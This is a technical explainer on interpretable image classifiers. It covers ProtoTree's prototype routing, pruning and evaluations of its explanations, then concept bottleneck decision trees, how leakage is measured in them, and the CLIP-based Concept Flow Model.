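The idea of a prototype comes from an earlier model, ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network). ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each class, scores each one's similarity to the closest patch of the image, and computes each class's logit as a learned weighted sum of the scores. For 200 bird species it therefore needs 2,000 prototypes. It explains a prediction by showing patches of the image beside the prototypes they resemble, an approach called "this looks like that". ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a tree, and its prototypes don't belong to particular classes.

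### How an image moves through the tree

The convolutional layers of a ResNet50 turn a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. An added layer reduces each cell to 256 numbers for birds, or 128 for cars. A prototype has as many numbers as a cell, so a node can measure its distance to all 49 cells. It keeps only the smallest distance, d, and calculates

P(right) = exp(−d)  and  P(left) = 1 − exp(−d)

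An exact match has a distance of 0 and goes right with probability 1. At a distance of about 0.69, both branches are equally likely.

Suppose the root looks for a red throat and its right-hand child looks for a long bill. The closest cells are at distances of 0.2 and 1.5, so the probabilities of going right are 0.82 and 0.22.

| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 0.82 × 0.22 | 0.18 |
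| Right, then left | 0.82 × 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Left at the root | 1 − 0.82 | 0.18 |

Each leaf holds a probability for every class. With soft routing, the prediction is the average of all the leaves' probabilities, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. A node doesn't record where it found its closest cell, so a red flower beside the bird could count as a red throat.

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) squares the distance in the formula. That would change the two probabilities to 0.96 and 0.11, so a builder should check which version the code uses.

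### Training the nodes and the leaves

Gradient descent trains the CNN and the prototypes together, using the ordinary classification loss. The leaves have their own update rule, because training them by gradient descent as well gave worse results. For every training image, each leaf receives credit for the image's true class:

credit = (probability of reaching the leaf × the leaf's probability for the class) ÷ the tree's probability for the class

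Suppose an image reaches a leaf with probability 0.64, and the leaf assigns the true class a probability of 0.5. The leaf then contributes 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 to the tree's probability for that class. If the tree's total probability for the class is 0.4, the leaf's credit is 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8.

A softmax turns the leaf's total credits into its new class probabilities, which exaggerates any differences. With two classes, totals of 10 and 5 become 99.3% and 0.7%. A leaf that receives almost no credit gives every class about the same probability. This fits Nauta and colleagues' observation that most leaves either settle on one class or stay nearly uniform. They update the leaves after every small batch of images rather than in a separate pass through the data, which roughly halves the training time.

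### Removing nodes and choosing pictures

The builder sets the height of the tree before training. A tree of height 9 starts with 511 nodes and 512 leaves. A tree needs at least as many leaves as classes. With 200 species to classify, accuracy was 41.8% with 128 leaves, 81.0% with 256, and 82.2% with 512.

Pruning then removes the uninformative leaves. For birds, these are the leaves whose highest class probability is at most 0.01, where a leaf that gave every class equal probability would have 0.005. Pruning also removes any node that has lost every leaf on one side, since only one branch remains. This removed 60.5% of the nodes in the bird trees, leaving about 202, and changed accuracy by less than 0.02 points. In car trees of height 11, it removed 90.5% of the nodes, leaving about 195.

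A tree with two branches at every node has one more leaf than nodes. The bird trees therefore have about 203 leaves for 200 species, and the car trees about 196 for 196 models, so a typical class has a single leaf. If the males and females of a species look different, images of both must still take the same branch at every node on the way to that leaf. Having one leaf per class makes the tree compact but limits which patches can be useful near the root.

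After pruning, the method replaces each prototype with the closest cell from the training images and shows the matching part of the photograph. The average distance to this cell was only 0.002, and the replacement changed accuracy by less than 0.01 points. Unlike a word from a list, the picture is therefore a real example of what the node matches.

The photograph shown at a node is only one example, and others may fit the prototype almost equally well. In the published trees, the photograph has to come from a class that the tree can still reach below the node. Nauta and colleagues added this restriction to make the photographs easier to interpret. It increased the average distance to the prototype by less than 0.0001, but it could replace the photograph with one of a different bird.

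The finished tree can also use hard routing. Choosing the leaf with the highest probability gave the same answer as soft routing on 99.9% of bird images. Taking the likelier branch at each node gave the same answer on 98.7%, with an accuracy of 82.07% compared with 82.20% for soft routing. A bird image passes through 8.3 nodes on average, and never more than nine. The paper calls the agreement between soft and hard routing "fidelity", but this measure compares two ways of running the same tree, not a tree with a separate network.

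### Accuracy and size compared with ProtoPNet

Nauta and colleagues tested their trees on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, and on Stanford Cars. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes | Accuracy on cars | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 86.1% | 1,960 |
| One ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
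| Three ProtoPNets | 84.8% | 6,000 | 91.4% | 5,880 |
| Three ProtoTrees | 86.6% | 605 | 90.3% | 586 |
| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |

The best uninterpretable models in their comparison reached 87.5% on birds and 93.8% on cars. Five trees together come close to that on birds, but a reader must then follow up to 45 decisions, and the trees may give different reasons.

ProtoTree's lead over a single ProtoPNet on birds probably has little to do with the tree. The ProtoPNet figures come from a smaller network, ResNet34, and the ProtoTree for birds started from a network pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) ran both models on the same five CNNs, all pretrained on the more general ImageNet. ProtoTree scored between 68.7% and 73.2%, and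 ProtoPNet between 78.0% and 80.2%. With a network pretrained on plants and animals, ProtoTree again reached 82.2%. Without a suitable pretrained network, using the tree is therefore likely to reduce accuracy.

The tree has a clearer advantage in size. Nauta and colleagues count about eight decisions per image for the tree and 2,000 for ProtoPNet, because every ProtoPNet prototype affects the comparison between classes. The difference is much smaller for a reader who only wants the evidence for the predicted species, since ProtoPNet has just ten prototypes for that species.

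### When a missing patch decides

Every left branch in a ProtoTree depends on the absence of a patch. Nauta and colleagues see this as an advantage because it reduces the number of prototypes and resembles how people narrow down possibilities in the game "Guess Who?". Similarly, a bird guide might separate two species by a stripe that only one of them has.

In the tree, however, "absent" only means that no cell was close enough to the prototype. The bird may have a red throat but be facing away from the camera. A path that reads "no red throat" doesn't distinguish a throat of another colour from one that is out of sight.

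One leaf is also always reached by going left at every node, so the tree recognises that leaf's class only by the absence of the learned patches. A photograph of an unrelated object, such as a teapot, could reach this leaf with high confidence. If the distance to the learned patch is 3 at each of eight nodes, the probability of going left every time is 0.66.

Rules about absence depend heavily on which classes the model has to distinguish. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes a rule that classifies a room as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. That may work for a short list of rooms, but a garage would satisfy it too. One ProtoTree separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by checking for a green leaf, because terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. A catbird photographed against the sky could therefore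 take the wrong branch.

A left branch has no matching patch to show as evidence. A builder could still display the closest cell and its distance, so that a reader can see whether the relevant part of the bird was visible.

Another solution is to require positive evidence for every branch. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) uses the evolutionary tree of the species and learns a separate set of prototypes for each child of each node. An image goes to a group of species because it shows something typical of that group. This needs more prototypes and a hierarchy chosen in advance, but it avoids defining classes only by missing features.

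### Whether the picture shows the right place

To draw a node's picture, ProtoTree finds the closest cell in the 7 × 7 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. This assumes that a cell describes the pixels directly beneath it. In a deep CNN, though, a cell's numbers can depend on a much larger area, sometimes the whole image, so the pixels that matter may lie outside the displayed patch.

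Xu-Darme and colleagues checked this on both ProtoTree and ProtoPNet. They trained the models with the published code and compared three ways of locating the important pixels: the original enlargement, Smoothgrads, and PRP (Prototypical Relevance Propagation), from *This looks more like that* (2021). Smoothgrads measures how sensitive the similarity score is to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies of the image. PRP traces the similarity score backwards through the network's layers to the pixels.

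For each method, they masked up to 2% of the image, starting with the pixels the method ranked highest, and measured the similarity again at the same cell. If a method has found the right pixels, the similarity should fall sharply. They also counted the patches that missed the bird, meaning those with less than 5% of their highlighted pixels on it. The table shows the results for ProtoTree on birds, with masking scores converted to the average share of similarity that remained.

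| Method | Similarity left, training patches | Similarity left, test patches | Training patches missing the bird | Test patches missing the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged grid | 98.0% | 95.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| Smoothgrads | 90.5% | 82.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| PRP | 76.5% | 65.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Masking the pixels that ProtoTree displays for a node hardly affects the node. The default pictures are therefore poor evidence of what the nodes respond to, even though the tree's calculations are exactly as described. The pictures also make the model look worse than it is, because over a third of the prototypes seem to show background in them, while only one does with PRP.

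This complicates Nauta and colleagues' argument that background patches such as the green leaf can usefully reveal a bias the model has learned. Some nodes that show such patches may be responding to the bird next to the leaf. It would be sensible to redraw a suspicious patch with PRP before concluding that the model relies on the background.

PRP's low figure doesn't show that the nodes respond only to birds, because a patch with 6% of its highlighted pixels on the bird would count as relevant. The prototypes also respond to larger areas than the pictures suggest. The similarity fell below a fifth of its original value only after Xu-Darme and colleagues masked about 7% of the image, while a single cell of the grid covers about 2%. They tested patches from new images only at nodes where the image took the right-hand branch, so the results don't cover decisions based on a prototype's absence.

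### Whether a node finds the same part each time

A patch that shows a bird's head suggests that the node looks for heads. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of claim on ProtoTree and four other prototype models, using bird photographs in which people had marked 15 body parts. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on user studies such as HIVE, which take a lot of human effort.

The researchers drew a 72 × 72-pixel box around the point where a prototype matched best and noted which body parts fell inside it. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part, such as the head, falls inside the box in at least 80% of the test images of the prototype's class. The stability score is the average share of images in which the box still contains the same parts after the researchers add slight random noise.

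| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% |

The ranges cover the same five CNNs as the accuracy comparison. ProtoTree scored lowest of all the models on nearly every measure. At most about one in five of its prototypes stayed on one body part, so a reader who names a node after the part in its picture will usually be wrong about other images.

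However, several features of the test may lower ProtoTree's scores. The boxes come from the enlarged grid, which Xu-Darme and colleagues found often marks the wrong place, especially in ProtoTree. The consistency score also assumes that each prototype belongs to a class, whereas a tree's prototypes serve many classes. A node that detects red wherever it appears would fail the test, even though red is a valid concept. The low scores are strong evidence against naming nodes after body parts, but weaker evidence that the nodes have no stable meaning.

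Huang and colleagues argue that more accurate models also have more consistent and stable prototypes. This was broadly true across the models they compared, but not among versions of ProtoTree. The version pretrained on plants and animals had an accuracy of 82.2%, about ten points higher than the others, but its consistency was only 16.4% and its stability 18.4%. An ensemble of five trees reached 87.2% accuracy with almost the same low scores, so higher accuracy doesn't show that a tree's prototypes have become more reliable.

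Their own model keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum but trains the deep layers to preserve the pattern of similarities between locations found in earlier layers, where each cell depends on a smaller area of the image. It also lets each prototype contribute only to its own class. A tree could use the same training for its deep layers, but restricting each prototype to one class wouldn't suit it, because a node near the root has to sort many classes.

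### Whether the match looks like a match to people

Even a correctly located patch doesn't show why it matched the node's learned patch. A white pelican's beak could match because of its orange color, its length, or its texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for identifying which features matter. The authors tested it only on ProtoPNet, though they say it also works for ProtoTree.

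They changed one property of an image at a time (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture) and measured how much its similarity to the prototype fell. If shifting the hue lowers the similarity from 4 to 2.5, hue gets a score of 1.5 for that image. A property's overall score for a prototype is an average over the training images, weighted toward those that match the prototype well. A plain average would make every property look unimportant, because changing an image that never contained the patch has little effect.

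Many of the results matched what a person would expect, but some didn't. One prototype shows a webbed foot but responds mainly to its red colour, and it also matches birds with red feet that aren't webbed. Another shows a red eye but responds to a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. The obvious labels, "webbed foot" and "red eye", would have been wrong, even though each picture showed the right place.

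The scores also vary between images. A prototype that depends mostly on shape can match a particular photograph because of its hue or texture, so a single description may not cover all the prototype's matches. The changes aren't completely separate, since smoothing away texture can also blur shapes. As a statistical check, the paper presents extremely small p-values as evidence that scores from training and test images do not differ, but such values would normally indicate that they do. The individual examples are more convincing than this check because a reader can compare them with the other birds that match each prototype.

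Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tried to make the network rate image patches as similar when a person would not. They too tested only ProtoPNet. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice, to make a prototype of a bird's head match another part of the bird, such as the stomach. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each image and counted a success if the match moved for at least one of them. It worked on 99.5% of 200 correctly classified images with one network and on 93.0% with another. In the examples they show, the predicted species stayed the same but the explanation became absurd.

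This noise was designed to cause failure, and neural networks are known to be vulnerable to it. Their other experiment used image compression, which can cause problems by accident. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Three networks trained this way scored between 80% and 82% on test images compressed in the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% on the originals. The prototypes still showed parts of birds, so a user looking at them could not have known that the matches depended heavily on the compression.

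Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success rate of the noise attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compressing random training images from every species worked much better against the JPEG problem. Accuracy on the original images rose to between 76% and 78%, and the similarity scores became less erratic, though some of the problem remained.

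ProtoTree probably shares these weaknesses, because it also compares prototypes with cells of a CNN's feature map. A wrong match could do more damage in a tree with hard routing, where one changed answer can rule out the correct class, than in ProtoPNet, where it changes one term of a long sum. Hoffmann and colleagues' figures don't measure this difference, so a builder would have to repeat the experiments on the tree.

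### Better pictures and later trees

A builder can make some repairs without changing the tree, such as redrawing the patches with PRP, showing how much colour, shape and texture matter at each node, or showing several matches. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives each prototype several training patches instead of one. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but show different parts of the body, the reader can see that the prototype matches colour rather than body part. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of the original models.

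Nauta and colleagues noticed that nodes near the root were sometimes harder to interpret than those near the leaves. They attribute this to the tree's binary structure, because a single patch near the root has to divide a large and varied set of birds into two groups. They suggest that nodes with several prototypes and more than two branches might help, and propose letting a person replace an unwanted prototype with a patch chosen by hand.

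Much of the later work improves the prototypes without using a tree:

- *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than earlier methods on four CNNs.
- *Tell me why* (2025) applies the consistency and stability tests to FunnyBirds, a dataset with more precise labels for body parts. It also measures how much of a prediction the displayed prototypes account for.
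- Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that earlier prototypes often repeat one another. They form theirs by clustering the features of large pretrained vision models.
- *OPAL* (2026) trains the prototypes of a class to respond to different regions of an object, and in its examples they find similar regions across images of the class.

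These methods give each class its own prototypes, so their results may not carry over to a tree whose prototypes have to separate groups of classes.

Other researchers have kept the tree and changed the network beneath it. *ViT-NeT* (2022) places a tree with prototypes on top of a vision transformer and reports better accuracy and interpretability than the methods it was compared with. *ViTree* (2024) criticises ProtoTree and ViT-NeT for comparing vectors that people can't inspect and for spreading a prediction over many paths. ViTree selects actual image patches and follows a single path, which makes it clearer which patch the model used at each step, but a reader still has to work out what about the patch mattered.

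Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, extend ProtoTree to insects, using photographs and DNA sequences from 516 species. Each node combines the similarity to an image prototype with the similarity to a genetic one:

s = σ(m) × s(DNA) + (1 − σ(m)) × s(image)

Here m is a learned number, and σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes this weight towards 0 or 1, so that each node uses either the photograph or the DNA. To decide where DNA is worth its cost, the method first trains a tree on photographs alone and keeps the nodes that lead to accurate leaves.

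With hard routing, this tree can classify an insect from a photograph alone if the insect's path contains only image nodes. Soft routing would require the answer at every node, including those that test DNA, so every insect would need a genetic sample.

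## Giving each node a set of named concepts

A ProtoTree learns its patches before people try to name them, whereas a concept bottleneck model starts with named concepts. The builder lists the concepts, trains a network to score each one, and gives only the scores to the final classifier. If that classifier is a decision tree, every node tests a named concept.

### Two stages, trained apart or together

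In the model, a concept predictor, often a CNN, turns an image into concept scores, and a label predictor turns those scores into a class. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish hard models from soft ones. A hard model rounds every score to yes or no before passing it on, while a soft model passes on the probability, so "solid breast pattern" may reach the tree as 0.62.

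A builder can train the label predictor on the concept labels that people supplied, or on the outputs of the finished concept predictor. The third option is to train both parts together on a combined loss:

Loss = L(class) + λ × L(concepts)

Here λ sets how much concept errors count toward the total loss. If λ is small, the concept predictor can lower the total loss by getting some concepts wrong in ways that help predict the class.

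One practical advantage of these models is that people can correct them. If the network misses a red throat, the user can set the score for that concept to 1, and the tree takes the other branch. The correction is only reliable if the score represents a red throat and nothing else.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept's score often carries information about something other than that concept, which is called leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez explain in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a label predictor trained on concept probabilities predicts classes better than one trained on the true concepts, but this makes the concept predictions worse.

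Ragkousis and Parbhoo's results on handwritten digits show how large the effect can be. The concepts were six measurements of each digit, such as thickness, length and slant, each sorted into small, medium or large. The label predictor was Entropy-Net, a small network that also produces logical rules.

| Training | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 46.3% | 89.9% |
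| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1% | 90.6% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2% | 83.4% |

The first row shows that six rough measurements aren't enough to tell ten digits apart. In the last row, the model gets nearly every digit right even though its concept scores have become less accurate. A score still labelled "length: large" must therefore carry information about the digit that has little to do with length.

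Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure leakage in bits:

Leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the class y. The first term is the uncertainty left when the yes-or-no concepts c are known, and the second is the uncertainty left when the probabilities ĉ are also known. Suppose two species have identical yes-or-no concepts and 50 images each, so the first term is 1 bit. A threshold on one probability then splits the images into two groups of 50, each with 40 of one species and 10 of the other. The uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

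Several groups have since proposed other measures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses separate scores for leakage between the concepts and the task and for leakage among the concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also starts from information theory. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) introduces a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. Schoen and colleagues call it the first to quantify leakage directly, though Ragkousis and Parbhoo had already quantified it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method has an advantage for trees because it can locate leakage at a particular node.

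### Locating leakage with a second tree

To find leakage, Ragkousis and Parbhoo grow one tree on hard concepts, then grow a second tree on soft concepts from the leaves of the first. They also tried growing the two trees separately, but the results were too different to compare. Even if both trees have the same concept at the root, different thresholds send different images down each branch, so nothing below the root can be matched up.

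1. Grow a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of images per leaf.
2. Collect the training images at each leaf. For the concepts tested on the way there, replace the yes-or-no value with the network's probability, adjusted so that it reflects how often the network is right. Leave the other concepts as they are.
3. Try to split the leaf further, with the same minimum number of images. The information gained by each new split is the leakage at that node.

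The hard tree had already stopped finding splits under the same limit, so a new one has to come from the probabilities.

On a smaller task with only the digits 6, 8 and 9, three of the tree's 15 paths gained an extension. The largest gain came from a threshold on "length: large", which raised accuracy on its path from 44.9% to 57.7% and leaked 0.23 bits. With probabilities from a jointly trained network, the same path reached 80.7%, with 0.97 bits of leakage.

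The bird experiment used 45 of the 112 available concepts, to imitate an incomplete list.

| Model | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Hard tree | 46.5% |
| Hard tree with soft extensions | 47.4% |
| Soft tree throughout | 55.6% |
| Network without a concept bottleneck | 84.4% |

Confining leakage to the leaves lowers accuracy by about eight points compared with the fully soft tree, but leakage may not account for the whole difference. The hard tree was trained on true concepts but is applied to predicted ones, which were right 94.8% of the time. If errors were independent, all the answers on a path of eight questions would be right for only 65% of images. A tree trained on the predicted probabilities can adjust its thresholds to the network's usual mistakes.

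The same results also provide an argument for trees. Entropy-Net reached 65.2% on the birds with soft concepts, but the rules extracted from it had a fidelity of only 46.9%. A tree's rules have a fidelity of 100% because they are the model.

One of the extensions separates the Red-headed Woodpecker from the Red-bellied Woodpecker, a distinction the 45 concepts cannot make. It splits on whether the network gives "solid breast pattern" a probability of at least 70%, which it usually does for the Red-headed but not for the Red-bellied. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that this is because the Red-headed has a pure white breast, while the Red-bellied often shows orange dots.

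This is leakage by their definition, but a dotted breast is plainly relevant to whether the breast pattern is solid. The labels may be at fault, because the researchers gave every image of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so the yes-or-no values could not record differences between individual birds. A gain in bits therefore measures whatever the hard labels leave out, and some of that may belong to the concept's proper meaning. The builder has to look at the images on both sides of a split to tell whether it does.

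The method is more useful for finding concepts missing from the list. Leakage on the birds fell as Ragkousis and Parbhoo added more groups of concepts, and a leaf with a large gain shows where a new concept would help. A threshold that makes no sense can also expose bad labels. In a tree for intensive-care records, patients were more likely to survive if the network gave a probability above 90% that their kidney condition was severe, which the researchers took as a sign of noisy annotation.

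### A soft tree as the final classifier

Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales (2024), in *On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models*, use a tree to make predictions rather than to inspect them. A CNN extracts concepts from the image, and a soft decision tree uses them to classify it. Gradient descent can train the CNN and the tree together. They report results competitive with the best existing methods on two image datasets.

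In a soft tree of the usual kind, each node computes a weighted sum of all its inputs and turns it into a probability:

P(right) = σ(w · ĉ + b)

Suppose "wheel" scores 0.9 and "eyebrow" 0.1, with weights of 3 and −2 and b = −1. The sum is 1.5, so the probability of going right is 0.82. A node with two concepts is still readable, but one with 45 has no obvious name, even though every input has one. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) make a related objection to this model, that every node receives the full list of concepts and every leaf contributes to the prediction.

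Joint training also makes leakage more likely, as happened with the digits. A builder who chooses this design should train a hard version of the same tree for comparison.

### A short list of concepts for every node

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model gives each node its own, shorter list of concepts. It needs no concept labels because it relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a vector, and the vector for a picture of a furry animal should be close to the vector for "fur texture". Most of their experiments use the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which is a vision transformer, so the results do not show how the method would work on a convolutional network. ViT-B/32 produces vectors of 512 numbers and stays frozen throughout.

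To build the tree, the method averages the CLIP vectors of each class's training images and clusters the averages, much as NBDT clusters class weights. It then prunes the least distinct merges, which leaves fewer nodes with more branches each. Most of the experiments use four inner nodes.

A language model reads the list of classes in each group and gives the group a name. Like NBDT's WordNet labels, these names come from the class names, not from anything the node computes.

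A language model also writes the concepts, which are short visual descriptions of each class. A node's candidates are the descriptions of all the classes beneath it. The method removes any that contain a class name, since "cat whiskers" would reveal the class, and any that nearly duplicate another. It then fits a classifier to the remaining candidates' CLIP scores, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the concepts with the largest weights.

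To route an image, each node compares the picture's vector z with its concepts:

P(child j) = softmax((z · Cᵀ) W / T)ⱼ

The rows of C are the vectors of the node's phrases, so z · Cᵀ is a list of similarity scores, one per concept. W holds the weight of each concept for each child, and the temperature T controls how strongly the node favors one child over another. Suppose the root has two concepts, "fur texture" with a score of 0.30 and "side doors" with 0.15. If the weights are 2 and −1 for "animal" and −1 and 2 for "vehicle", the sums are 0.45 and 0. At T = 1 the probability of "animal" is 0.61, but at T = 0.1 it is 0.99. The temperature matters because CLIP's scores tend to lie close together.

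The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned correction for that class. Training adjusts the weights, temperatures and corrections to make the true class more probable.

With real concepts, the tree does as well as flat models, which feed all their concepts into a single layer. When each model used 60 concepts, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and two published flat models, LaBo and PCBM, reached 90.9% and 91.2%. A plain linear classifier on the CLIP vectors reached 94.6%.

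### Replacing the concepts with random phrases

Wang and Paschke also trained both kinds of model with meaningless phrases in place of the concepts. Each phrase consisted of one to five words drawn at random from an English dictionary. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should do badly with these phrases.

The table gives accuracy with random and real phrases. The flat model with real phrases is LaBo.

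| Images | Flat, random | Flat, real | Tree, random | Tree, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| Human actions | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| Birds | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

The flat model performs almost as well without real concepts on CIFAR-10, and just as well without them on ImageNet. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads its concept weights as an explanation.

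A phrase's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture's vector, whatever the phrase says, so a classifier can recover the entire vector from the scores of enough phrases, even nonsense ones. Suppose the vector had only two numbers, a and b, and two nonsense phrases gave the scores a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half the difference is b. For a vector of 512 numbers, about 512 phrases are enough, and the ImageNet models had 1,000.

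Each node in a tree must decide from its own phrases. Wang and Paschke prove that the total number of random phrases has to grow in proportion to the number of nodes to keep every node's classes separable. They conclude that the tree is a structural barrier to leakage, and cite its fall to 76.5% on CIFAR-10 as evidence.

Nonsense concepts reduce the tree's accuracy much less on the bigger datasets. On ImageNet, the tree loses only 3.3 points.

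### Meaning, or fewer concepts per node

The tree might score lower with random phrases only because each node has fewer of them to use. Sixty phrases shared among four nodes leave about 15 for each decision, whereas the flat model uses all 60 at once. To test this, Wang and Paschke gave each node of the tree as many random phrases as the whole flat model. These are the results on CIFAR-10.

| Random phrases per decision | Flat model | Tree |
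|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| 16 | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| 64 | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| 128 | 91.0% | 90.4% |

A flat model with 16 random phrases scores about the same as the tree did with 60 spread over four nodes. Pruning the tree to a single node raised its accuracy with 60 random phrases back to 88.4%, and a penalty that made the flat model use fewer of its 60 phrases lowered its accuracy to 75.8% at one setting. The tree's low score with random phrases therefore comes from limiting how many concepts each node uses, and a flat model can be limited too.

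Limiting the number of concepts may still be worthwhile, and the tree seems to be a good way to do it. Wang and Paschke used penalties to match the number of effective concepts per class in the tree and in PCBM, this time with real concepts only. With five concepts per class, the tree reached 90.7% accuracy and PCBM reached 85.9%. With three, the tree reached 90.6% and PCBM 84.4%. So the tree is more accurate than PCBM when both use few concepts, at least on CIFAR-10. Nobody repeated this comparison with random phrases, so it doesn't show that the extra accuracy comes from what the concepts mean.

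There are two reasons to be careful with the matched figures. First, PCBM needed a penalty of 0.8 to get down to five concepts, while the tree needed 0.02, and a strong penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, which can itself lower accuracy. Second, the tree's concept count is odd. Without a penalty, the tree reportedly uses about 7 concepts per class on CIFAR-10, but every concept sits at a node above at least two of the ten classes, so 60 concepts in use would give an average of at least 12 per class. Either many of the weights are close to zero or concepts are counted differently for the tree and the flat model.

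Selection also makes the 15-point gap between the tree's real and random phrases harder to interpret, because the real concepts were the best of a long list while the random phrases were not selected. In a separate experiment, Wang and Paschke filled the tree with real concepts picked at random from the candidates, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.3%, compared with 92.3% using their selection method. Selection therefore seems to account for more of the gap on CIFAR-10 than real descriptions do. On birds, unselected real concepts scored 57.5%, about ten points above random phrases, so the descriptions themselves probably help more there.

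A fairer control would use the same method to select the best 60 phrases from the pool of 30,000 random ones. If these performed nearly as well as the best 60 descriptions, the meanings of the words on the nodes would contribute little to the tree's performance.

### Grouping the classes at random

In the second control, Wang and Paschke kept the real concepts but scrambled the class hierarchy by clustering random vectors instead of the class averages. They also tried NBDT's method of clustering final-layer weights.

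| Images | Random groups | NBDT-style groups | Groups from CLIP averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Human actions | 81.5% | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Birds | 60.4% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 60.4% | 70.8% | 71.2% |

Random groups lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 points. A node can evidently separate an arbitrary group of classes by weighting its concepts, so here too accuracy on ten classes is no evidence that the model recognises "animal" or "domesticated". The language model would also have named a random group, because it only summarises the list of classes it receives.

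Grouping matters much more with 200 classes, where it makes a difference of 5 points or more on birds and over 10 on TinyImageNet. Each node in these trees has only about 100 concepts, and a sensible group lets many classes share them. Part of the difference might come from the shape of the random trees, since clustering random vectors may produce different branches. Shuffling the classes around a fixed tree, as *Making Better Mistakes* did, would remove any effect of shape.

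For birds, the NBDT-style groups were slightly better than the ones from CLIP averages. Wang and Paschke think CLIP's general-purpose vectors are probably too coarse for telling species apart.

The accuracy gap between the tree and the plain linear classifier comes almost entirely from requiring named concepts, not from the tree itself or either kind of sensible grouping. When Wang and Paschke removed the concepts and let each node use the full CLIP vector, the tree scored 94.7% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the linear classifier. On human actions, the tree scored 93.7% without concepts and 85.4% with them.

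### Concepts that are not in the picture

Wang and Paschke acknowledge that a node's concepts can score highly even when the picture doesn't show them. In one of their examples, a photograph of a Belted Kingfisher activated the concept "orange streaks", which the bird in the picture doesn't have. In another, a bowling scene activated "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards.

In the oddest case, the model correctly classified a picture of a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, with a path probability of 98.8%, but the top concepts at the root included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the second came from the word "clean" in the class name. The concepts at the last node were sensible, such as "weight plates visible on barbell".

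Wang and Paschke attribute the problem to CLIP, which matches a whole picture with a whole phrase and doesn't check whether a particular object is there. A score of 0.15 for "child-sized cleaning tool" means only that the picture is somewhat closer to that phrase than to others, but a reader who sees the phrase beside a node will naturally think the tool was detected. As a possible remedy, they propose models that link phrases to regions of the picture.

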